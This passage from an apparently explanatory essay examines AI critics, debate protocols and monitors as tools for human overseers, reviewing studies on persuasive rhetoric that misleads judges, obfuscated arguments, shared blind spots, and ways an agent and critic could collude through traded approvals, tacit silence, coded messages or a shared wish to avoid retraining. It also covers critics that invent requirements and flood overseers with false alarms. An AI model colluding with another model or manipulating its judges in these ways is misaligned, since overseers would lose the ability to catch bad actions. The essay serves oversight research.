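The consultant changed more minds than the debaters did, but about as often toward the wrong answer as toward the right one. People were also more confident after a consultancy than after a debate, although their answers were no better. An overseer who hears only the agent's side may likewise overestimate how well she understands the decision.

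About half of the debate group began with a false belief about the general topic. In one example, the false belief is that supersonic aircraft have never existed, and the judge has to say whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only explored the idea. One debater brings up Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The other replies that a government cannot ban something that does not functionally exist.

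Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among judges who started with such a false belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who started with a true one. Neither change is statistically significant by itself. If the pattern is real, a debate can greatly improve the accuracy of an overseer who wrongly believes that her database keeps no log, but she may still be more likely to be wrong than right.

An overseer could use her confidence to decide when to look for more help. When Carro and colleagues pooled the debate judges with people who had read a debate before a group discussion, 61.3% of all judgements were correct. Of the 28% of judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were correct. Combining several judges may help too. When the researchers put individual judges into groups of three after the fact and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups went from 45.8%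 correct before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with one another made people more confident but no more accurate.

A company might also use a weaker model as the judge. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and most of these models probably knew the facts already. They also consider whether debate works best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. The human results don't fit that idea easily, because the human judges were presumably the furthest behind the debaters and still improved.

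The questions were simpler than most decisions about an agent's action. Each depended on a single fact, such as whether a type of aircraft had existed. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

### Arguments written to exploit the judge

The debaters in that study had to defend their positions but were not specifically told to exploit people's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when one side exploits them in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzle were most inclined to blame. Neither was allowed to invent evidence, and the judges had not read the story.

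The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways: relying on information introduced early on, using logical fallacies, adding professional-sounding jargon, or making the arguments longer with an extra supporting reason. Each kind of rewriting helped the true accusation in some versions and the false one in others. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, either original or rewritten, and named the culprit.

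On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was individually significant, so the study does not show which of them worked. Liu and colleagues had also screened the debates beforehand, keeping a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other, so the result may overstate the effect of rhetoric in general. But training a critic to persuade also selects for whatever persuades, and it can continue for thousands of rounds.

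Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using the technique, and they were less likely to choose that side than other participants were (48% against 63%). Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on matters such as motive. Looking for physical evidence may improve judgement, or better judges may look for it anyway.

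Judges were right 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% of the time when it came second. Order may not explain the gap, because the true accusation always came first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, and the two stories where it came first may have been easier. If order does explain it, critics would be at a disadvantage, since an overseer normally reads the agent's proposal before the critic's reply.

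Together, these rates mean that judges named the right suspect only about half the time, hardly better than chance. The false accusation was designed to be tempting. A critic's alternative may be tempting for similar reasons, for example because a vendor's snapshot sounds reassuring. An overseer may therefore do no better than these judges if she has only the arguments to go on.

### Judges that checked for themselves

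*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives more detail about when a weaker judge model benefits from a critic. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the critic was a copy of the model that had proposed the answer. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no hidden information to reveal.

In the table below, the gain is how many points higher the judge scores, out of 100, than when it hears only from the proposer. The score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. The last column shows how often the judge had worked the matter out for itself when it reached a correct verdict after a debate.

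| Stronger model and judge | Task | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | 31% |
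| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 53% |

(The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.)

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one logic puzzle in eight, yet it gained about as much from debate as judges that were much closer in ability to their debaters. This is good evidence that a judge can assess answers it could not have produced. The puzzles probably made judging easier, because each comes with worked examples on which a judge can test a proposed rule, even one it would never have thought of.

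Judging was easier than generating in all five pairings. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems could tell whether a given answer was right 76% to 91% of the time. But this advantage was not enough to make debate useful, since debate helped in only three pairings. In those three, the critic was better at recognising wrong answers than the judge was when it had only the answer, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said. The same two judges checked more for themselves when there was no critic, so a critic may discourage an overseer from thinking for herself.

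The researchers present the two conditions as a hypothesis, since they had only five pairings. The pairings that benefited also had the most capable models, so the experiment cannot show whether the conditions or the models' capability explains the benefit. An organisation could test the conditions before relying on a critic by giving overseers and critics past decisions with known outcomes. It could then see whether the critics recognise bad actions more reliably than the overseers, and whether the overseers check the critics' claims.

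Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts in the three pairings that benefited. If the same is true of people, an overseer could spend the time checking one good objection instead of hearing more rounds. That would not suit every case, because the honest adviser in Willis's open debate needed a second chance to speak.

### Forecasts with an error that nobody can find

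So far the judges have considered fairly short arguments, but a critic may need a long forecast of an alternative's consequences to show that it is better. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions and a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In such an "obfuscated argument", both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but there are so many steps that neither knows where the error is. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being false.

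A dishonest debater can build such an argument without planning the error. It starts with the answer it has to defend and adds a plausible claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. If the answer is wrong and the debater adds ten such claims, each with an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand, so at least one is almost certainly false, but the debater does not know which.

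Suppose a critic proposes replaying the transaction log and supports this with a 200-step forecast. Each step is a small claim, for example that the log has no gap between nine and ten o'clock, or that the repair tool restores customers before their orders. The replay works only if every claim is true. The agent has data from many replays on similar systems, most of which failed, but it can't identify which claim is false this time.

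If each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true, independently of the others, the whole forecast has a chance of

$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82.$$

If each of the 200 claims has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. The overseer should reject the forecast in that case but accept it if each claim has a 99.9% chance, so she would have to tell a 99% chance from a 99.9% chance. Checking a few claims will not help much. If exactly one of the 200 is false and she checks ten at random, she has a 5% chance of finding it.

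The overseer can't solve the problem by rejecting long forecasts, because an honest critic may need one too. A dishonest agent could then reply that there must be an error somewhere in it, and she would see much the same exchange as before. Barnes and Christiano found no obvious way to tell the two situations apart.

Honest arguments get long because experts often know things for reasons they cannot easily spell out. A database administrator who has seen dozens of replays may be 90% sure that one will fail, but have no short proof to offer a beginner. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that a chain of reasoning that is short for an AI model can become too long to write out if a person must be able to judge every step. For example, if the length grew with the square of the number of steps, a thousand steps would become a million.

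Such forecasts matter most for actions that nobody can try first or undo afterwards, because a successful trial replay would make the forecast unnecessary. When a model recommends a plan because of its expected consequences, Barnes and Christiano want it to say what those consequences are, but obfuscated arguments make it hard to reward a model for doing so honestly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a model trained with debate is safe, therefore requires a form of debate that avoids such arguments.

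### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules that shift the burden of finding the error. One model, the prover, makes a claim and supports it, while the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities.

1. The prover breaks its claim down into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
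3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

In earlier versions of debate that break arguments down like this, the opponent had to find the flaw in the prover's argument. Here, the prover has to find a flaw in the estimator's probabilities, and the estimator wins if neither can find one.

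With the log, the critic would be the prover and the agent the estimator. The agent suspects an error but doesn't know where it is, so it gives each of the 200 claims a probability of 99%, which makes the whole forecast unlikely. If the critic knows that a particular claim deserves a much higher probability, it can pick that claim and defend it, perhaps by pointing to a timestamp that the overseer can read for herself. But if the critic's forecast is an obfuscated argument, the critic has no reliable way to show which probability is wrong.

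An honest critic also loses if its argument is fragile. If each of the 200 claims has a 99.9% chance of being true, the agent can still say 99%, and the critic may be unable to prove such a small difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore introduce a condition they call stability, which requires that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the probability of the main claim. The forecast fails this condition, because lowering each probability from 99.9% to 99% reduces the main claim's probability from 82% to 13%.

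An argument from several tests is more stable. Suppose the critic proposes three independent checks of the repaired copy, and passing any two establishes that the replay worked. If the copy has a 90% chance of passing each check, it has a 97% chance of passing at least two. If the agent lowers each probability to 85%, the chance of passing at least two is still 94%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a similar example from programming, in which a model that writes a large change to a program also has to supply tests. Together, the tests can make it likely that the program works, even though no single test is conclusive.

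Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win against any estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with a comparable amount of computation, even if the prover's argument is unstable. The procedure therefore needs stability to accept true claims but not to reject false ones. It rejects a true claim that has only unstable arguments, which they describe as erring on the side of safety.

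That description fits the training of a model, where rejecting a claim means not rewarding it, but it fits the overseer's decision less well. If the critic has to prove that the log is better and fails, she goes ahead with the agent's rebuild, which may be the worse choice. If the agent has to prove that the rebuild is better and fails, she refuses it and may leave the database corrupted. Someone has to decide in advance which of these mistakes is more harmful and assign the burden of proof so that a failed proof doesn't lead to it. When an action can't be undone, the burden should usually be on the agent.

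The proofs also assume that the models can break the problem down into claims a person can judge reliably. The guarantee for the estimator is an average over many questions, and it assumes that the estimator has adapted to a particular prover. It describes where training could lead and does not certify any single decision. The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers, who are now coauthors, found and corrected the error.

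When Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the protocol from *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) online, Barnes replied that the technical work impressed her. But she did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts, and she wanted more experiments. In one such experiment, researchers trained language models with this protocol on multiple-choice questions about long texts. They report that the method failed, and they attribute this to a mismatch between the game-theoretic guarantees and how language models learn, not just to insufficient scale.

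## Collusion and shared blind spots between agent and critic

An overseer can only judge an alternative that somebody mentions. The fifth premise is that the critic is independent of the agent, so the two neither collude nor share errors. If this premise is false, a critic can be worse than none, because an overseer who reads a review that finds nothing better than the agent's proposal may approve a bad action with more confidence than she would have had alone.

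### Three reasons for a critic's silence

In the database case, suppose the critic reports that it looked for a better option than the backup and found none, although replaying the log would have saved the day's orders.

The agent and the critic may collude by trading approvals. For example, the agent's proposal could contain a phrase that the critic recognises as a request for approval, and the agent would approve the critic's proposal in return when they swap roles.

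They may also collude tacitly, without exchanging messages. Two petrol stations on the same road can keep their prices high for years without discussing them, because each expects the other to match any cut. Similarly, both models could know about the log and not mention it, each expecting the other to do the same in later cases. This works only if staying silent earns more points overall than speaking up. If mentioning the log earns the critic one point today but loses it 0.2 points in every later case, because the agent retaliates, the critic does better by staying silent when it expects more than five later cases.

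Or the models may share a blind spot. Neither thought of the log, or both ruled it out for the same bad reason.

(A critic can also leave out the log because its reward favours the vendor's snapshot. That takes no cooperation, and a better reward would fix it.)

The overseer sees the same silence each time, but a developer who can run tests may be able to tell the explanations apart.

| What the developer does | If they have a deal | If they collude tacitly | If they share a blind spot |
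|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords the agent's proposal before the critic reads it | The critic may mention the log | No change | No change |
| Gives the critic the problem but no proposal from the agent | The critic may mention the log | The critic may mention the log | No change |
| Pays the critic much more for a better option | The critic may mention the log | The critic may mention the log | Little change |
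| Searches both models' reasoning and messages | Finds the log and the deal | Finds the log | Finds no log, or a bad reason for rejecting it |

None of these tests is conclusive. A critic that mentions the log when offered a higher reward may have been withholding it before, or may just have searched harder. If nothing changes, a blind spot is the most likely explanation, but the critic could have recognised the test and deliberately left the log out. A model's written reasoning may also omit things that influenced its answer.

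### The cost of missing the same things

Suppose two critics each miss the best alternative in 20% of cases. If their misses are independent, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If the misses have a correlation of $\rho$, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the critics always miss together, the chance that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the chance that each one misses. With $\rho = 0.6$ this comes to 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6%, more than three times as much.

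The formula also applies to an agent and a critic, and there the loss is larger than it looks. Suppose the agent too misses the best alternative in 20% of cases. Those are the only cases in which the overseer needs the critic to find it. Dividing the formula by $p$ gives the chance that the critic misses the alternative when the agent has missed it:

$$p + \rho(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.68.$$

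A critic that finds the best alternative 80% of the time overall would therefore find it in only 32% of the cases that matter. A critic's overall accuracy can be a very misleading measure of how well it checks a particular agent.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers would tempt anyone, so some agreement above the random rate is to be expected. But whatever the cause, a critic that chooses the same wrong answer as the agent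 can't catch the agent's mistake.

Kim and colleagues also examined which models make the same errors. On the smaller leaderboard, their regression implies that two models one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same answer 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models, counting only questions both models in a pair got wrong. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 points. On the larger leaderboard, high accuracy adds 5 points, a shared company about 7 and a shared architecture about 8. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

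Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so any measure of similarity has to correct for that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. For two models that are right 90% of the time, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is at least 81%. A value of 0 means that the models are no more alike than chance would make them. Among 130 models, the more capable ones were more alike by this measure, even though the researchers compared each model only with models from other developers. They could not establish why. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that a different architecture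 may not be enough to avoid it.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern and explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. Shared errors alone can therefore make one model appear to be protecting another.

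Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs in a general test. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 on that test and 0.60 on a safety test. At an error rate of 8%, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one model is wrong, a second model is also wrong about 60% of the time.

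To show what this does to a panel of $n$ judges, Hossain and colleagues calculate an effective number of independent judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}},$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation. The three frontier models count as 1.4 judges, and a hundred judges with the same correlation would count as fewer than two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that adding judges beyond the fifth brought almost no benefit.

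Frontier models and small open models had nearly unrelated errors, with a correlation of 0.07. But an overseer needs a critic that is accurate where her agent is not, and low correlation alone doesn't ensure this, since random guesses are also unrelated to everyone's errors. The small models were right on only about two thirds of the pairs. Adding five of them to six frontier models raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5% in the general test, still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached by themselves. In the safety test, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best.

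Judges of different kinds can share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster systems called decision models, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these may not be errors, since the human raters sometimes disagreed.

Most of these studies count verdicts, but a critic only has to mention the right option once. The difference is large in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested fifteen models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%. An overseer who heard from all fifteen would almost always hear the right answer, but she would have to recognise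 it, sometimes when the other fourteen models disagreed with it.

These models also chose from options that somebody had written down. A critic has to come up with its own, and models may be even more alike when they do that. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. No study has measured how often an agent and a critic fail to think of the same alternative, so the 0.6 in the arithmetic above is an illustration, although measured correlations between frontier judges come close to it.

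### Ten reviewers and a flaw that did not exist

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a case in which a shared error got past reviewers whose job was to catch it. Agarwal used AI agents to look for security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the agents reported a "padding oracle". In a padding oracle attack, someone sends altered versions of an encrypted message and learns from small differences in the software's responses whether each one decrypts to something with a valid format. Enough of these responses can reveal the message.

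The campaign used more than 80 agents. Ten dedicated reviewers, including a more capable model acting as arbiter, unanimously agreed that the flaw was real. In Agarwal's summary, all of the 80 or more agents endorsed it, including the adversarial reviewers. Another instance, starting fresh, then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Two of them used wrong keys and should have produced different responses if the flaw was real, but the responses were identical.

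All the agents had assumed that a valid format means the software has recovered the real key, but this is true only for the original message. If an altered message happens to have a valid format, the software recovers a wrong key, which then fails a later check. An attacker therefore sees the same response as for an invalid format.

Collusion would be a strange explanation here, because the adversarial reviewers were told to refute the claim. If ten reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a false claim, all ten would miss it about once in a thousand times. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it mostly reflected one shared assumption. Agarwal also reports the opposite mistake, in which agents unanimously dismissed a flaw that turned out to be real.

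In the database case, the agent and several critics could all assume that the log is on the damaged disk and is useless. Another critic from the same family would probably assume this too, but an administrator could look at the disk.

### Bribing the supervisor

Economists have a standard model of a supervisor who sides with the person she supervises. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole describes an owner who employs an agent and a supervisor. The agent's output depends on his effort and on conditions, but the owner sees only the output. When conditions are good, the agent can produce the same output with less effort, so he wants the owner to think they are bad. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the true conditions, and she can hide this proof but not forge it.

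If the agent gains more from the supervisor's silence than she gains from reporting, he can pay her to hide the proof and both benefit. Tirole assumes they keep this bargain even though no court would enforce it. The owner can prevent it by paying the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the agent would pay to suppress it, or by reducing what the agent loses from a report.

A critic and an agent can both gain if the critic stays silent. Suppose an agent receives 1 point if the overseer approves its action and 0 if she refuses, and the critic receives 0.3 points for exposing a better alternative. Both gain from the critic's silence if the agent returns a favour, such as silence in a later case, that is worth more than 0.3 points to the critic and loses the agent less than 1 point. If the critic instead gains exactly what the agent loses, no bargain within the game can benefit both.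 The rewards in the DeepMind study have this property, although a single model learned both roles there.

Unlike the supervisor in Tirole's model, a critic can fabricate evidence, so a large reward for exposing the agent may encourage false reports as well as honest ones.

### Whether diverse systems would collude

Tirole's owner has two employees, but an AI developer can use many models and decide what each one knows. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, makes the best-known case that these measures are enough to prevent collusion, even among systems far more capable than people. The later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints the argument with comments.

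Drexler argues that collusion is easy when the systems are few, have similar histories and objectives, can communicate freely, and repeatedly face the same kind of decision and can see what the others did. It is also easier if only some of the systems need to take part. It becomes hard when many different systems have opposed tasks and limited channels between them, when each makes one decision without knowing the wider circumstances, and when a single defector can expose the rest. Developers have other reasons to want most of the conditions that make collusion hard. Different critics improve the quality of answers, for instance, and a fixed model that treats each problem separately gives more stable results.

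His point about defectors is particularly relevant to critics, because collusion to stay silent fails if even one critic names the log. If each of ten critics had an independent 20% chance of naming it, at least one would do so 89% of the time. But if the ten were copies that reasoned identically, the chance would stay at 20%. Drexler's argument therefore depends on diversity among the critics, which the studies of shared errors suggest is scarce among the most capable models.

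The main objection is that a designer cannot expect to outwit the systems being kept apart. If twenty systems much more intelligent than people would all do better by cooperating, they may find a way to do so that the designer did not foresee. They may not even need to communicate, since each could predict how the others reason and choose to cooperate if they would too. Drexler answers that dismissing a promising approach would take something closer to a proof than general claims about intelligence.

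Other defenders of his position argue that systems with unrelated goals have no more reason to help each other than to help people. The objectors reply that two systems with different goals can still gain from a deal to share what they obtain, unless every gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Opposed rewards are meant to create that situation, but the goals a model ends up with may differ from the reward it received in training. For example, if an agent and a critic both came to prefer that nobody retrain them, they would have a shared interest however strictly their scores opposed each other.

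Some people accept Drexler's case for large, carefully designed groups but expect two-player debate to fail once the players are capable enough. This seems the most reasonable reading of the argument. An agent with a single critic meets one of his conditions for easy collusion, and the convenient choice of using the same model for both meets another.

Most of this dispute concerns systems that do not exist yet, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages and coordinated without authorisation. This makes it harder to assume that models will stay separate because a developer intended them to. It is weaker evidence about an agent and a critic with opposed rewards, which have less reason to cooperate than agents working on similar tasks.

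### What the remedies fix

Using a critic from another developer probably helps somewhat with shared blind spots. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 items produced by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a fresh session, together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85.

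The mixed pair still missed 65 errors. Based on how many each reviewer found separately, they would have missed about 54 if their misses were independent, so the counts imply a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from using a different model, since GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. On the material where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The numbers also depend on an automatic matching program that can count an error as found when the reviewer pointed to the right line but didn't identify the error.

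In Hossain and colleagues' general test, errors were about as correlated across frontier models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Using a critic from a different developer is therefore worth trying, but it can't be assumed to make the critic independent. It may help more against collusion than against shared blind spots, because models with different histories should be less able to predict each other or recognise each other's signals.

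What a critic reads may matter more than who built it. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, paired each of four small models with each of three records to make twelve monitors, which checked payments while an attacker tried to mislead them. In two studies, how often two monitors failed together had rank correlations of 0.746 and 0.698 with whether they read the same record, and −0.099 and 0.010 with whether they were the same model. The design explains part of this, since a forged invoice can fool only the monitors that read it. But an agent that writes the critic's only description of the database is in a similar position to the forger. If the description leaves out the log, even a very different critic may miss it. The developer can avoid this by letting the critic inspect the system directly.

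Opposed rewards discourage deals and tacit collusion because a critic loses reward by staying silent. They cannot directly give a critic knowledge it lacks, although a critic with more to gain may search harder. They also encourage critics to invent objections, as DeepMind's critics learned to do.

Another option is to hide the agent's reasoning from the critic. This removes a place for coded messages and makes the critic less likely to adopt the agent's assumptions. Agarwal's method hides it from some reviewers for that reason. But hiding it did little to reduce blind spots in Song's data. When the same Claude model reviewed its work in a fresh session, without the conversation that had produced it, it scored only slightly higher than in the original session and found largely the same errors, because a new session does not change what the model knows.

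If the critic never sees the agent's reasoning, it cannot answer the agent's claims, which the honest adviser in the chess debates needed to do. The critic can avoid this problem by working in stages. It first examines the database and names the action it would take, before seeing the agent's proposal. Then it reads the agent's case and responds. If both choose the backup independently, the overseer learns a little more from their agreement than if the critic had read the agent's argument first.

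The best way to test whether these measures have worked is to plant cases where the developer already knows a good alternative. For example, a developer can corrupt a test database whose log is known to be intact, and count how often the critic mentions the log when the agent does not. This exposes the critic's omissions whether they come from collusion or a shared blind spot, unless the models recognise the test. Hossain and colleagues recommend something similar for panels of judges, using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes they share.

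If the developer writes a bad proposal and attributes it to the agent, the test measures the critic's general ability, which was 80% in the earlier arithmetic. To measure the 32%, the critic's success rate on cases the agent got wrong, the developer has to run the real agent on many cases with known best repairs and give the critic only those in which the agent chose something worse. A hundred such cases would give that rate to within about nine percentage points, enough to tell a critic with a serious blind spot from an independent one.

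If the critic fails, the developer can rerun the same cases with a different critic, a higher reward or no proposal from the agent, and see which change leads the critic to mention the log. But the developer can plant only alternatives that somebody already knows about, so the critic will pass when the people who write the tests share the models' blind spot.

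## When the critic proposes too many alternatives

An organisation that worries about blind spots can use several different critics, but the overseer then has more to read. If each of ten critics independently raises a false alternative in 10% of decisions, she will see at least one false alternative in 65% of them. The precautions that support the fifth premise therefore make the sixth harder to satisfy, which is that the alternatives are few enough for her to weigh.

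Flooding means proposing so many alternatives or objections that the overseer cannot find or weigh the ones that matter. A critic may do this accidentally, by reporting too much, or strategically, to hide the important option among irrelevant ones. In either case, the overseer of the corrupted database could miss the transaction log.

### Right about one time in six

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and a better alternative exists in 2% of them, or 20. The critic finds it in 90% of those cases and raises a false alternative in 10% of the other 980. The overseer receives 18 real alternatives and 98 false ones, so only about one in six deserves her attention. In general, the share that are real is

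$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,r},$$

where $b$ is the share of decisions with a better alternative, $d$ is the critic's chance of finding it, and $r$ is the chance of a false alternative when there is nothing to find.

If the critic found every better alternative, the share of its suggestions that are correct would rise only from 16% to 17%. Halving the rate at which it proposes an alternative when no better one exists would raise the share to 27%, and cutting that rate to 1% would raise it to 65%. The share also depends on the agent. If 20% of the agent's decisions had a better alternative, 69% of the original critic's suggestions would be correct. So as the agent improves, a larger share of the same critic's suggestions are false.

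If each alternative takes twenty minutes to check, the 116 take about 39 hours, or a little over two hours for each real one. That is worth the time if a better alternative saves a day's orders, but not if it saves ten minutes. By the earlier rule for equal gains and losses, she also has to judge more than 84% of the alternatives correctly to gain more than she loses. After a dozen false alternatives she may stop reading and miss the 18 real ones.

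### CriticGPT and the price of a longer list

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports an early measurement of this problem. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and rated critiques of it, and the training rewarded the kind of critique they rated highly. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

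CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug, but also a false or petty one. McAleese and colleagues built a setting that trades one against the other. The system writes 28 critiques of the same code and keeps the one with the highest

$$s + \lambda n,$$

where $s$ is a second model's estimate of how highly people would rate the critique, $n$ is the number of passages it criticises, and $\lambda$ is the setting. Raising $\lambda$ over the range they tried took the average from two criticised passages to five. The longer critiques left out fewer serious problems and contained more spurious ones. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance is best for the people who use the critiques, and there may be no general answer, because it depends on how much a missed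 bug costs and how long a false one takes to dismiss.

Contractors also edited critiques that CriticGPT had written. They often deleted comments and less often added any. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, though still more than critiques people wrote alone. This is encouraging, but the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each critique. The database overseer can delete a bad suggestion only if she can tell that it is bad.

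In another test, closer to everyday use, CriticGPT read ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, and people rechecked the answers where it reported a problem. In 24% of those cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% were rated that low. CriticGPT therefore helped people find flawed answers, but about three in four of its reports did not change the rating much.

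### Reviewers that reject correct work

Models have become much better at finding faults since then, but many still report faults in correct work. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave twelve models 114 pairs of hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. One design in each pair met its specification and the other did not. The models saw one design at a time and could not simulate it. Altogether, they rejected correct designs 325 times and missed faulty ones 59 times.

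Half of the designs were faulty, which makes false alarms look less serious than they would be in practice. The table below applies the error rates of five of the models to 1,000 designs, 20 of which are faulty.

| Reviewer | Faulty designs it accepted | Correct designs it rejected | Real faults among its reports | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 19 | 18 | 52% |
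| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 20 | 52 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 20 | 129 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 19 | 283 | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 20 | 576 | 3% |

All five catch nearly every fault, so anyone who tested them only on faulty designs would think them equally good. (Haiku's low rate of false alarms rests on just two rejected designs, so its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is uncertain.)

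Some rejections came from models misapplying the rules of Verilog, and others from requirements the models had made up, such as a particular style of reset. Similarly, a critic might object that the database rebuild should run at night when nobody had asked for that. Asking a model again does little to help. When Mahmud drew five answers from the same model, all five agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs.

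In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found a similar tendency in five somewhat older models that judged short Python programs. The models wrongly rejected correct programs more often when also asked to explain the verdict and propose a fix. This casts some doubt on the second premise, because asking a critic for an alternative may itself make it more likely to decide something is wrong.

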